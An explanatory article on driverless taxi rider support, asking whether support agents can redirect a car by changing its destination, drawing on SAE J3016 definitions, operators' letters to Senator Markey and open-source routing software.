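# Rider support in driverless taxis: whether a support agent can redirect the car by changing its destination

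## Who does what in a driverless taxi

A driverless taxi is a car for hire with no human driver. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car, steers, brakes and monitors the road. The company that runs the service is the operator. Waymo, the leading operator in the United States, had about 3,000 cars and gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo's *Contact Support* explains that a rider who needs help can talk to a human rider support agent by tapping a button on the car's screen or calling from the app.

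Suppose a rider on her way home asks a support agent to send her to a pharmacy instead. The agent enters the pharmacy's address, and two blocks later the car turns left rather than going straight on. In one sense the agent caused that turn, since the car would not have made it without the new address. But the automated driving system (ADS) worked out the route and drove it. The agent did not steer or choose a gap in traffic, and may not even have had a view of the road.

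A destination change can alter where the car goes without the agent driving it. It may replace the trip's end point, or add, move or remove a stop along the way. Whether the agent can make the change depends on what the operator allows, and a rider may have to enter the new address in the app herself.

### Three levels of decision

The pharmacy trip involves decisions of very different sizes. SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions most of the industry uses, divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational parts in *J3016* (2021). It borrowed the scheme from a 1985 paper by John Michon.

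Strategic effort is trip planning, which means deciding whether to go, when, where and by which route. Going to the pharmacy instead of home is a strategic decision. Tactical effort is maneuvering in traffic, such as moving into the left lane before the turn. Operational effort is the split-second corrections that a human driver makes without thinking, such as the small steering adjustments that keep the car in its lane.

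These decisions also differ in urgency. A choice of destination can wait for a phone conversation, but a steering correction must be immediate. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay between a car and its remote staff at about 150 milliseconds for centers in the United States and 250 for those abroad, not counting the time the person needs to think.

From this scheme comes the term on which most later arguments turn. The dynamic driving task is all the real-time tactical and operational work of driving in traffic, "excluding the strategic functions such as trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints". That wording appears in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a preview of the technically equivalent text that SAE International published with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The definition goes on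 to list six subtasks:

- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- watching the road for objects and events, and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning maneuvers
- making the car noticeable, with lights, signals or the horn

Nothing on the list involves choosing the destination. The exclusion also covers waypoints, so adding a stop on the way home is outside the dynamic driving task too. By SAE International's definition, an agent who enters the pharmacy's address has therefore done none of the driving, even if the car changes course as a result.

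"Strategic" decisions are not necessarily made by humans. SAE International notes that a ride-hailing fleet may automate timing, route planning and even the choice of destination, within purposes that a dispatcher sets. Waymo already automates route choice, telling riders that its cars plan a route before the trip starts and may change it on the way. In the pharmacy case, a human may supply only the address, while software makes every other strategic choice.

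The other complication is that riders can sound the horn. Waymo told California's utilities regulator in January 2026 that riders could now do this themselves (*Advice Letter 0004*, 2026). SAE International's list of driving subtasks includes sounding the horn, but SAE presumably didn't mean that a passenger who honks becomes a driver, which is a reason not to apply the list too mechanically.

### Remote assistance, remote driving and the minimal risk condition

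The current edition of J3016 dates from April 2021, but the June 2018 edition still circulates widely. SAE's periodical, SAE Update (2021), lists remote assistance and remote driving among the terms added in the 2021 revision, so an argument about remote staff that relies on the 2018 text lacks the two definitions it most needs. The wording may change again, since iTeh Standards lists the ISO version as due for revision.

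In the 2021 text, remote assistance means that a person at a distance gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS performs the whole dynamic driving task throughout. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the ADS to proceed. In another example, the assistant supplies a new path around unannounced roadworks. This path is a short route past the obstacle and does not change the trip's destination.

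The notes to SAE International's definition class instructions about which destination to select, or when to start a trip, as dispatch functions and not remote assistance, "even if the same person performs both". Remote assistance may include giving the ADS "revised goals and/or tasks", but this does not extend to a new address. The agent who redirects the car to the pharmacy is thus neither driving it remotely nor, on SAE's terms, remotely assisting it. BSI (2023), the British standards body's vocabulary, is broader on this point and counts information given to a vehicle's occupants as remote assistance as well.

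In remote driving, a person who is not at the car's own controls performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. This includes braking, steering, accelerating and selecting gears. The remote driver has authority to overrule the automated driving system (ADS) on the car's motion.

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, used an example to explain the difference between remote driving and remote assistance to SAE International's editors. A double-parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the car can only get past by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic, so it signals the operations center. The pass would look much the same from the sidewalk either way, but it is remote driving if a person at the center steers the car with a joystick, and remote assistance if the person sends instructions and the ADS carries out the pass.

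Wendling added that the joystick makes the car a Level 3 vehicle and the instructions make it Level 4. At Level 3 the ADS depends on a person who stands ready to take over, while at Level 4 it can bring the car to safety unaided. Her distinction is a little too simple, because the level depends on whether the ADS needs a human to reach safety, and a Level 4 car can also have a remote driver. J3016 itself gives the example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a fault, after which a remote driver takes it back to its yard.

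Operators differ on whether remote staff only advise the car or sometimes drive it. Waymo describes its remote assistants as giving advice that the automated driving system (ADS) may use or reject. According to a second-hand account in TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026), Tesla told Senator Edward Markey that its remote workers occasionally drive cars at up to 10 miles per hour.

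When a trip "cannot or should not be continued", a user or an ADS may bring the car to a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash. This happens after a system failure or when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. A Level 4 ADS must be able to reach this state without human help. The car may stop in its lane or first move out of traffic.

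A car parked outside the pharmacy is stable and stopped, as it would be in a minimal risk condition, but it has reached its destination. The distinction is less clear when a rider asks to stop partway. SAE International gives the example of a passenger pulling an emergency lever, after which the ADS either reaches a minimal risk condition or stops in its path. The passenger has ended the trip despite having no role in the driving.

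### The people involved

J3016 lists five kinds of human user: driver, passenger, fallback-ready user (who stands by to take over at Level 3), dispatcher and remote assistant. The roles in a working taxi service only partly match this list.

| Person | Part in the trip | Nearest term in J3016 |
|---|---|---|
| Rider | Sits in the car; may choose the destination | Passenger |
| Account holder | Booked the ride; may be somewhere else | None |
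| Rider support agent | Talks to the rider and handles requests | None; "responding to customer requests" is a fleet operations function |
| Remote assistant | Advises the ADS when it meets a situation it cannot manage | Remote assistant |
| Remote driver | Steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance | Remote driver |
| Dispatcher | Puts the car into service; may set destinations and start times | Driverless operation dispatcher |
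| Roadside crew | Goes to a stopped car and may drive it by hand | In-vehicle driver, once at the wheel |

SAE International defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle, but a passenger can still choose where it goes. In a statement to Jalopnik for *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo said that riders can change their destination or add stops in the app at any time, which alters the car's course. They can also tell the car to pull over.

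The rider is often the account holder, but an operator cannot assume so. In Austin, people book Waymo cars through Uber. Up to four people can travel together, and a rider can contact support through Uber's app or Waymo's in-car screen. Waymo also lets riders aged 13 to 17 travel alone in some cities with a parent's or guardian's permission. If a 15-year-old riding alone asks an agent to change the drop-off, the request does not come from the adult who permitted the ride.

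In the taxi trade, dispatching a car means sending it to a pick-up or drop-off point. J3016 formally defines the term more narrowly, as placing the car into driverless service by engaging the ADS. However, the note on remote assistance treats selecting destinations as a dispatch function, which is closer to the trade's usage. The broader sense fits the pharmacy case because an agent who enters an address is dispatching the car, whatever their job title.

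Of the operator's workers on the list, only the roadside crew have to go to the car. If a Waymo car stops and cannot continue, Waymo has promised on its help pages that a crew member will arrive within a few minutes and drive the rider to the destination. The car then has a conventional driver, so most of the terms above no longer apply.

One worker may hold several of these roles. SAE International states that the roles do not overlap, but that people may perform them in varying sequences during a single trip and that a remote assistant may also take on other fleet duties. Within five minutes, a worker at a small operator could answer the rider's call as a support agent, enter the pharmacy's address as a dispatcher, and approve a path around a delivery van blocking the curb as a remote assistant. With a joystick, she could also become a remote driver. Identifying her role at the moment the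 car moved would require knowing which command she sent, because her job title would not show it.

Larger services tend to separate the jobs, sometimes physically. Motional, which develops driverless taxis, told Markey that its remote assistants see only through the car's exterior sensors and cameras and have no access to cabin audio or interior cameras. (His office published the letter alongside Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, from a trucking company.) Motional's assistants cannot hear a rider ask to go to the pharmacy, so someone else has to take that request. Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from the automated driving system and do not watch any car continuously. About 70 are on duty at a time, roughly one for every 43 cars. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that, within that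 group, only the US-based Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle.

Riders tend to discover this separation of roles when something goes wrong. In Fortune's *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (2025), a support agent spoke to the rider over the car's speakers as it circled a parking lot. The agent suggested a "routing issue" and could do little to stop the circling. Motor1 describes another Waymo rider whose car had turned into an active construction zone. The first agent tried to transfer him to a colleague, but the connection was poor and the rider decided to get out. He said it took more than five minutes to reach someone who could help get the car out.

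## What happens when a rider contacts support

Waymo said in *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, that its support agents typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. That figure covers only the first answer, whereas the rider in the construction zone was waiting for somebody who could get the car out.

The Passenger Safety Plan of March 2025, which Waymo attached to the filing, describes the support agent's job in some detail. Waymo submitted an update in January 2026, and Huneycutt (2026), who manages transportation licensing at the Commission, lists a later supplement on rider safety during operational disruptions. Agents' powers may therefore have changed since the 2025 plan.

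### Getting through to an agent

The support button in a Waymo car starts a call over a built-in two-way system. Anyone in the car can use the button, including a guest of the account holder. The app also offers phone calls, chat and email. Waymo recommends chat for simple questions and email for anything that can wait, since a reply may take 24 hours. Riders who cannot hear or speak on a call can also use chat. According to Waymo's *Accessibility features*, the in-car screens show spoken trip updates as text and display a message when an agent needs to call.

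The app also has a button that dials 911. According to Waymo, pressing it sends an urgent notification to support as well, and an agent may then call into the car.

Waymo opens a case record for every contact and sorts it by type of request. Someone investigating why a car changed course could start with that record, because it should show whether the rider asked for anything.

### When the operator calls first

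Agents also start calls when the car's diagnostics point to a problem. They may call because riders have not buckled their seat belts or, as Waymo tells new riders, because someone has boarded but not pressed the button to start the ride.

Support also contacts the rider when something serious happens. If the car detects a collision, an agent reaches the rider through the in-car speakers or by phone. Waymo also sends a roadside crew and contacts the emergency services, according to its *Fully autonomous FAQs*. When police stop the car, an agent calls the rider and talks to the officers through the same speakers. If someone tampers with the external sensors, the car stops and support receives an alert.

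The rider in the circling car had not called support. An agent began speaking to him after Waymo learned of the problem. Fortune reported that the rider suspected the agent was a bot because the agent avoided his specific questions.

Who started the call helps show who wanted the trip changed. If the pharmacy rider calls and her trip then changes, she probably asked for the change. If an agent calls about a suspected crime and then ends the trip, the operator made that decision, and the rider may have wanted to keep going.

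### What the agent can see and hear

When a Waymo agent takes a case, the support tool shows live information about the trip. Waymo does not list the details, but they probably include the destination.

Agents can also use the car's cameras. Waymo trains them to view a rider's surroundings this way to help riders with accessibility needs find their way. The safety plan covers what agents should do if they observe a rider who seems to be having a medical emergency, which implies they can see the cabin. Jalopnik reports that when a woman in San Francisco called support after men blocked her car, the agent said staff had seen the situation through the cameras. So agents may well have some view of the road too. Waymo does not say whether the images appear automatically or the agent has to open them.

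Waymo tells riders that it does not record in-car audio unless they speak with support. Uber, through which people book Waymo cars in some cities, goes further and says the microphones are never active unless someone calls Rider Support during the ride. A microphone can be on without recording, so only Uber's wording rules out an agent listening before the call. Under that wording, an agent asked to send the car to a pharmacy would not have heard the back-seat conversation that led to the request.

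### What Waymo's agents can do to a trip

Waymo has publicly described several things that a support agent can do or arrange:

- end the trip, so that the car pulls over
- delay the car's departure when a rider has trouble finding or reaching it
- have a car returned to a Waymo facility so that a former rider can collect lost property
- take a request for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle in Phoenix, which a human drives

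An agent's strongest power is to end the trip. The plan calls for agents to do this and call 911 if they see or learn of possible criminal behavior by a rider. They may also end the trip after someone tampers with the car. Waymo told Motor1 that agents can help passengers who need to pull over or end the trip.

The ADS, not the agent, picks where to stop, based on parking law, open curb space, the type of road and other traffic. In effect, the agent has changed the destination, but only to the next safe spot the ADS finds, which would leave the pharmacy rider short of the pharmacy.

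It is less clear whether the agent could instead type in the pharmacy's address. The plan's chapters on rider support and adverse events do not mention this ability. Waymo's accessibility page lists two things support can help with: finding the car at pickup and getting walking directions after drop-off. When Jalopnik asked what threatened passengers could do, Waymo's spokesperson said they could enter a new destination in the app and contact support for a 911 call.

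Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Markey, which is in the same file as Interiano's, also leaves unclear whether a support agent can redirect a car by changing its destination. Markey asked about remote assistance, and Waymo answered without describing what ordinary support agents can do.

Some evidence suggests that agents can do more than the plan lists. Under the lost-property procedure, somebody at Waymo can send a car to a new place after a rider contacts support, although the rider is no longer in the car and the person who enters the command may not be the agent who took the call. In Ars Technica's *I’m getting dizzy*, which survives as a repost on a blog, Waymo said of the circling car that its support agent "did help initiate maneuvers that helped resolve the issue".

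That suggests a larger role for the agent than Fortune's account, in which the agent could do little to stop the car. But "help initiate maneuvers" is vague. It could mean that the agent told the car to pull over, sent the destination again, or passed the problem to a colleague with better tools. None of this shows that Waymo's support agents cannot change a destination, and Waymo has not disclosed whether they can.

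### What riders can do for themselves

For most riders the gap matters little, because they can change the destination in the app. Waymo allows this even after the car has arrived, and the app may prompt the rider to adjust the drop-off. Under Waymo's *Advice Letter 0002* (2024), a rider who had arrived could change the location only before opening the door to get out. The 2025 plan no longer has that condition.

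If the pharmacy rider wants to collect a prescription and then continue home, she can add the pharmacy as a stop. Waymo allows up to four stops on a trip. The car drives away after dropping her off and may serve other passengers. When she is ready, she presses a button in the app to call a car, which may be a different one. Waymo keeps the itinerary for 30 minutes. If she takes longer, she pays the base fare again for the next trip.

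Each additional stop adds a small fee, and rearranging the stops may change the price even if the final destination stays the same. The rider cannot leave her bags or a companion in the car while she shops. If the stop is only to let a friend in or out, she can stay in her seat.

A rider who only wants to get out can press the pull-over button on the in-car screen or in the app. The car confirms the request aloud and on the screen, and tells the rider that it is looking for a safe spot. The result is much the same as when a support agent ends the trip. In either case, the car could take a while to stop on a busy street.

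Waymo's app does not accept a destination outside the approved service area, and its software will not create a route that leaves that area. The limit on routes presumably applies to support agents too, so an agent could not send the car to a pharmacy one street beyond the boundary.

The in-car screen does less than the app. Waymo's 2025 plan lists its functions as starting the trip, calling support, pulling over and locking the doors, but not changing the destination. A guest without the account holder's phone, or an account holder whose battery has died, could therefore stop the car but might be unable to send it somewhere else. These riders most need an agent who can enter an address.

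### When the call moves to another team

A support agent who cannot resolve a problem can turn to an escalation lead, or bring in a wider group of colleagues if the problem needs investigation. Problems with a trip in progress may go to the Event Response Team, whose members handle crashes, deal with police and riders, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. Under the 2025 plan, they are also trained in remote assistance tasks. Waymo describes this as the team whose members both talk to the rider and advise the ADS about the road.

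Waymo's other remote assistants have a narrower job, answering requests that range from checking whether a car is occupied or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo's letter, each worker's account can use only the tools that worker is certified to use. The automated driving system (ADS) resolves the vast majority of its own requests before a human answers.

This arrangement can make a rider's complaint hard to act on. For example, a van might block the curb outside a pharmacy, and the rider might tell her support agent that there is room to pass it. If the ADS has not requested help, Waymo describes no direct way to turn her remark into a path suggestion. The agent would probably have to go through Event Response.

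When the onboard software detects a trip interruption, Waymo immediately notifies its operational teams. Remote Assistance or Event Response staff then view the scene through the car's cameras and try to help the automated driving system past the problem, for instance by routing it away from an obstruction or helping it make a multi-point turn. Staff can also play recorded messages through the external speakers, including one that asks whoever is in the way to back up.

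In its January 2024 plan, Waymo stated that its Remote Assistance team did not operate its vehicles remotely. The team talked to first responders at the scene and could authorize a switch to manual driving. By March 2025, Waymo had moved those duties to Event Response and added in a footnote that Event Response agents could "remotely move" a car in very limited circumstances, such as getting it out of a freeway lane.

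According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the tool is for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder on a high-speed road. A specially trained Event Response agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder, so the tool cannot take a rider to a different destination. Waymo said that nobody had used it outside training. The letter also said that no human can start driving one of its cars remotely, which is hard to reconcile with the tool unless prompting a car forward at 2 mph does not count as driving.

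If the car cannot continue by itself, Waymo sends the roadside crew. Event Response agents can also authorize police officers to put the car into manual mode and drive it.

### Tesla's command list

At Tesla, the same remote assistance operators respond to requests from both the automated driving system and riders, according to the company's letter to Senator Markey of 26 March 2026. They monitor a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car whenever they like, because Tesla's software assigns the connections.

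If a rider requests help, Tesla says, operators can speak with her over two-way audio. If the ADS requests it, operators may advise the vehicle and change its trajectory or driving path. Tesla then says that operators can "additionally" issue individual commands, and gives these examples:

- nudging the car forward or backward, at low speed over a short distance
- locking or unlocking the doors
- rebooting systems
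- "Destination/way point modification"

The last item is the clearest statement in the file that a remote worker can change where a trip goes. "Way point" includes stops along the route, so the command appears to cover both versions of the pharmacy trip. Tesla does not say whether an operator can use it during a call that a rider started.

Tesla doesn't make clear whether a support operator can change the car's destination when a rider asks, or only when the automated driving system (ADS) has requested help. The same operators take both kinds of request, and Tesla introduces the commands after describing both, which suggests that operators can use them for either. But the sentence just before the list of commands is about requests from the ADS, so the commands may apply only to those. Tesla also says it may restrict certain functions depending on the vehicle's situation, but doesn't specify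 which functions or situations. Nor does it say whether the rider must agree to a new destination or is told about it before the car turns.

Tesla's operators can also take direct control of the car, and the letter largely confirms TechYes's second-hand account of this. Tesla calls it a last resort for rare cases in which every other intervention has failed. Operators can take control only at 2 mph or less and, if the ADS grants them access, can drive at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla gives a stricter condition, that direct input can begin only when the car is stationary, and does not explain the discrepancy.

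The stated purpose of the control is to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla field worker. Tesla describes the control as limited in scope and duration but gives no maximum distance. At 10 mph a car covers about 15 feet a second, so it would travel several blocks in one minute. A remote worker using Waymo's tool has far less to decide, because the tool has a single speed and fixed steering angles.

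### Zoox, Motional and May Mobility

The other driverless taxi companies did not describe how they answer riders, but this was not a refusal to disclose that information. Markey had asked about remote assistance, so they had little reason to discuss rider support.

Zoox calls its remote assistants TeleGuidance tacticians. Their tool gives them access to the ADS's visual and audio data and its planned actions. They can suggest a path, which the ADS may or may not follow, but they cannot drive the car. Zoox also says in its letter that tacticians have no access to riders' personal information, so a tactician presumably could not check whether the person asking for a new destination was the account holder. If Zoox allows trip changes by phone, someone else would have to make that check.

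Motional's remote agents, who cannot see or hear the cabin, mostly approve a plan the automated driving system (ADS) proposes or suggest another. One of the company's examples is two successive lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. In limited circumstances, such as an emergency scene, an agent may also direct the car to move or to stop safely while staff assess the situation. This is the closest Motional's letter comes to describing a redirected trip. The ADS still carries out the maneuver and will not proceed if it detects a hazard.

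May Mobility's agents can suggest driving choices, or approve ones that the vehicle proposes, when these fall outside its pre-approved driving behavior. They cannot control speed, braking, steering or path, and the ADS can reject, adjust or delay what they suggest. May Mobility also mentions a "route suggestion" but does not define it. In context, the phrase seems to mean a way through a difficult spot, so it is not good evidence that agents can change a car's destination.

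Markey's file has no letter from Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai or WeRide, which run driverless taxis in China. Waymo implies in its letter that some Chinese companies use remote driving. This is weak evidence because it is a passing remark by a competitor, and it is unrelated to what happens when a rider in Wuhan or Beijing calls for help.

### The operators compared

The table draws on the letters to Markey and, for Waymo, also on the March 2025 safety plan. Waymo has three rows because different teams hold different powers.

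| Operator and worker | Answers riders? | Can change the destination? | Can suggest a path? | Can move the car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, rider support agent | Yes | Not disclosed; can end the trip | Not disclosed; Waymo assigns this to other teams | Not disclosed; the ADS pulls over when the agent ends the trip |
| Waymo, remote assistant | Not described as doing so | Not disclosed | Yes | No |
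| Waymo, Event Response agent | Yes, when an incident calls for it | Not disclosed | Yes, with the right certification | Yes, forward at 2 mph onto a shoulder |
| Tesla, remote assistance operator | Yes | Yes, but Tesla does not say whether this applies when a rider calls | Yes | Yes, by short nudges, or by direct control at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Zoox, TeleGuidance tactician | Not stated in its letter | Not stated in its letter | Yes | No |
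| Motional, remote vehicle assistance agent | Cannot hear the cabin; letter does not say who answers | Not stated in its letter | Yes | Cannot drive it; can direct the ADS to move or stop |
| May Mobility, remote assistance agent | Not stated in its letter | Not stated in its letter | Yes | No |

The operators' internal manuals would probably fill several of these gaps. Markey asked for their remote assistance policies, including escalation procedures and the limits on when a remote worker may intervene. Waymo and May Mobility withheld theirs as confidential business information, and Tesla declined to answer parts of his letter, saying the answers would reveal trade secrets.

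## What a new destination changes inside the driving system

None of the letters to Markey explains what the software does with a new address. But the general method is public because some driving software is open source, including Autoware, whose developers publish its documentation, and Baidu's Apollo. Both show how engineers divide up the job, and operators have confirmed some of the steps. Neither shows how a Waymo or Tesla car works, though, and Baidu's own taxis may now run different software.

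In Apollo 3.0, a new destination goes first to the routing module, which finds the series of roads and lanes that leads there. A planning module then produces a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point, and a control module follows it by working the throttle, brakes and steering.

### From an address to a turn of the wheel

Suppose the operator lets its support agents enter addresses, and an agent enters the pharmacy's. A street address isn't precise enough for the car to drive to. Autoware's *Mission Planner* needs a position on the map and the direction the car should face there. It rejects the end point if that direction differs too much from the lane's, or if part of the car would extend beyond the lanes. The agent can therefore choose the pharmacy, but the software can reject a particular stopping place outside it.

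Autoware's documentation does not describe a check against a service area, but Waymo has confirmed that its own app and routing software apply one.

Next, the software computes a route. Autoware looks for the shortest path through the lanes on a stored map. For each stretch of road, it records a preferred lane and the neighboring lanes the car could use instead. The agent has no part in this step unless the operator's tool also lets her add waypoints. Waymo's cars also plan their own routes, but the company has not disclosed how.

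At this stage Autoware ignores pedestrians, other vehicles and road construction, so the route to the pharmacy might lead down a closed street. The car would detect the closure only when it reached the street, and might then request remote assistance. The support agent's new address would then have created work for a remote assistant who never heard the rider's request.

Redirecting a moving car is harder than setting a route for a parked one. Autoware can change the route only from a point some way ahead, and only if the car, at its current speed, will take longer than a set time to reach that point. The developers explain that the safety check on a new route is less rigorous than the checks on the car's actual path, so the car needs plenty of room. Whoever installs the software can also disable rerouting during automated driving, in which case the request fails. If the car is already pulling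 over in an emergency, that maneuver has priority and Autoware does not allow an ordinary destination change.

During a change, the route's status goes from "set" to "changing" and back to "set", according to Autoware's *Routing*. If an operator's software keeps a similar record, an investigator could use it to see when the new address took effect, which may be some seconds after the agent pressed the button.

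Once the route is set, the planner chooses lanes, gaps and speeds. Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* lists the route as one of the planner's inputs, along with what the car perceives and predicts, its own condition and position, and a detailed map. The route to the pharmacy may require a left turn at the second corner, but the planner, not the agent, decides when to change lanes and whether to wait for someone on the crosswalk.

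The controller then steers and brakes to follow the trajectory, without using the pharmacy's address. Operators have been most definite about these last two steps. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the ADS is responsible for all real-time driving, including any evasive action, and Motional and Zoox make similar statements about their own systems.

The ADS may still adjust the destination at the end of the trip. When a van is parked where the car should stop, Autoware can look for another spot if the app that set the route allows it. The rider could then get out a few doors down from the pharmacy even though the agent entered the address correctly. Without that permission, the car may be stuck until the van leaves.

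### From a destination to a steering wheel

The table compares an address with five other kinds of instruction that a person can send to a car. Operators differ in which ones they offer, as the previous section described.

| Instruction | What the person fixes | What the ADS still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Destination change | The end point or a stop | Route, lanes, speed, gaps in traffic, exact stopping place |
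| Waypoint | A place to pass through | The route between waypoints, and all the driving |
| Pull-over request | That the car should stop soon | Where and when it stops, and all the driving |
| Path suggestion | A line past one obstacle | Whether and when to follow it, speed, response to traffic |
| Short nudge | When the car makes a small movement, and sometimes in which direction | Not fully disclosed; Waymo's tool has a preset speed and steering angles |
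| Remote driving | Steering, speed and braking from moment to moment | Little, though some systems can step in to prevent a collision |

In Autoware, a waypoint is a place that the car passes through without stopping. To make the car stop at a pharmacy and then go home, an app has to split the trip into two routes and switch between them. Tesla's list of commands includes a "way point" but does not define it. If Tesla uses the term as Autoware does, a car given the pharmacy as a way point would drive past it.

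The pull-over request gives a person more control over when the car stops than over where. A path suggestion is far more specific. In an example from Motional, a remote agent draws a line for the car to follow around another vehicle stuck in an intersection. Such help is becoming rarer at Motional, which told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now.

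People can also change a car's route without changing its destination. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024) summarizes an industry guide that counts temporarily closing an area as remote assistance. If the closed area lies between the rider and the pharmacy, the car has to go around it.

*Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) ranks these kinds of input by how much the car has to do for itself. At the lowest active level, a person drives the car remotely, and at the second, software corrects that person's steering to avoid collisions. Above that, a remote worker helps the ADS interpret its surroundings, for example by identifying an object. At the next level the worker supplies goals or waypoints, and at the top the worker only approves an option the ADS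 has proposed.

This ranking is useful, but it puts all goals and waypoints on one level, even though the distance between them makes a large difference. Suppose the pharmacy is a 5-kilometer drive away in a city of square 100-meter blocks, 25 blocks east of the car and 25 blocks north. If the agent enters only the address, there are about 126 trillion equally short routes (the number of ways to order 25 moves east and 25 moves north). A real planner would rule out nearly all of them, since few sensible drivers turn at every corner, but the software would still be choosing the route.

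If the agent instead places a stop every 20 meters, she needs 250 of them, five to a block, and only one route is possible. The ADS still steers between the stops and brakes for pedestrians, but the agent has chosen every street and turn. If her stops are precise enough, she has also chosen the lanes.

SAE International's definition does not make this distinction because it sets no minimum distance between waypoints. On a literal reading, both the 250 stops and the single address count as equally strategic.

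In a non-binding discussion paper, the French Ministry for Transportation suggests a test based on time. It treats decisions on a scale of seconds as close to tactical driving, and those with a time step of more than ten or twenty seconds as strategic. In traffic moving at 30 to 50 kilometers per hour, a car covers roughly 100 meters in ten seconds. By this measure, a stop 20 meters ahead is well within the tactical range, and a pharmacy 5 kilometers away is far outside it.

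The ministry's test also depends on the reason for the instruction. Telling the car to turn off its route to avoid a hazard counts as intervening in its operation, but telling it to skip a stop for a reason unrelated to safety does not. A rider who spots a pharmacy and asks to turn at the next corner is harder to classify, because there is no hazard but the turn is only seconds away. The ministry accepts that some situations fall in between and need more analysis.

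It also matters when the agent enters the stops. If she enters all 250 before the car sets off, she has written a detailed itinerary, like a bus route, but if she enters them one at a time while watching the road through the car's cameras, she can respond to traffic and is much closer to driving. An agent's control therefore depends on how close together her instructions are, how few choices they leave the car, and whether she can revise them as the scene changes.

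This bears on a dispute about what counts as driving. *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the safety researcher Koopman, describes the industry's position that a remote worker without a steering wheel is not driving, and that the computer is therefore responsible for safety. Koopman rejects that position, and titled another essay *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*. The 250 stops give him some support, since a person could determine nearly all of a car's movements without a steering wheel. But his argument is much weaker for an agent who enters one address and moves on to other requests.

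### What the ADS can refuse

Most operators say the ADS does not have to do what a remote worker suggests. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, then rejoined the road after the remote assistant proposed it.

Other companies describe the same kind of safeguard in their letters to Markey. Zoox states that its ADS would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the remote worker was looking at an outdated picture. Nuro, which develops driving systems for other companies' vehicles, says its system is designed to override remote input that could create a safety risk. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so.

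The French ministry similarly distinguishes between giving a system instructions and commanding it. A system that receives an instruction takes it into account but remains responsible for carrying out the maneuver safely. "Refusal" can therefore mean that the ADS rejects a suggestion, waits before following it, or follows an adjusted version.

Tesla's case is less clear. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' answers, says every company claimed that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice. Tesla does not explicitly claim this in its published letter. It describes limits on remote commands, such as checking the connection quality and the car's condition before the car accepts any. Tesla may have said more in later correspondence with Markey's staff.

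These statements also describe how the systems are designed to behave. Waymo says it tests this behavior with every software release, but none of the letters reports how often an ADS has refused a suggestion or followed a bad one.

All the examples concern maneuvers and paths, which the ADS can compare with what its sensors detect. When the ADS requests a fact because its sensors could not determine it, the answer is harder to check. This seems to have happened in January 2026, when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

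A wrong destination is even harder for the ADS to catch. Suppose a pharmacy has two branches and the agent enters the wrong one, across town. The address is within the service area, the route is legal and the curb outside is free. The agent's mistake never requires an unsafe maneuver, so the ADS has no reason to reject the destination.

The ADS can also refuse an address that lies outside the service area or has no usable place to stop. It can refuse a change if the car is too close to the turn or already pulling over in an emergency. But none of these checks would detect an address for the wrong branch. Somebody would have to compare the new address with what the rider asked for.

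An operator's assurance that the ADS can reject bad advice is therefore relevant if a remote assistant suggests driving into a cyclist's path, but that ability would do little to protect a rider whose agent has chosen the wrong destination.

### How far the car travels during a delay

Instructions also differ in how much delay is acceptable. A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 meters a second. It therefore travels about 2.0 meters during Waymo's median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centers, and about 3.4 meters during the 250-millisecond delay for its centers abroad.

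The agent usually takes far longer than the network. Assuming an agent needs 10 seconds to understand the rider, find the pharmacy and enter the address, the car travels 134 meters in that time. A real call could easily take longer. Waymo says only that its remote assistants' replies take "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission in both directions, and that figure does not cover rider support agents.

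For comparison, Markey's office collected these figures from the other companies:

| Operator | One-way delay | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 1.3–1.9 m; 6.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent; 80 ms from agent to car | 4.0 m; 1.1 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 4.5 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Unknown |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some are averages and others are worst cases. Waymo's are medians, so half of its messages may take longer, and it did not give a worst case. A one-way figure also understates the delay between an event on the road and the car's response to the remote worker, because the picture takes time to reach the worker and the reply takes time to return. For Motional, the two directions add up to 380 milliseconds, in which the car travels about 5.1 meters.

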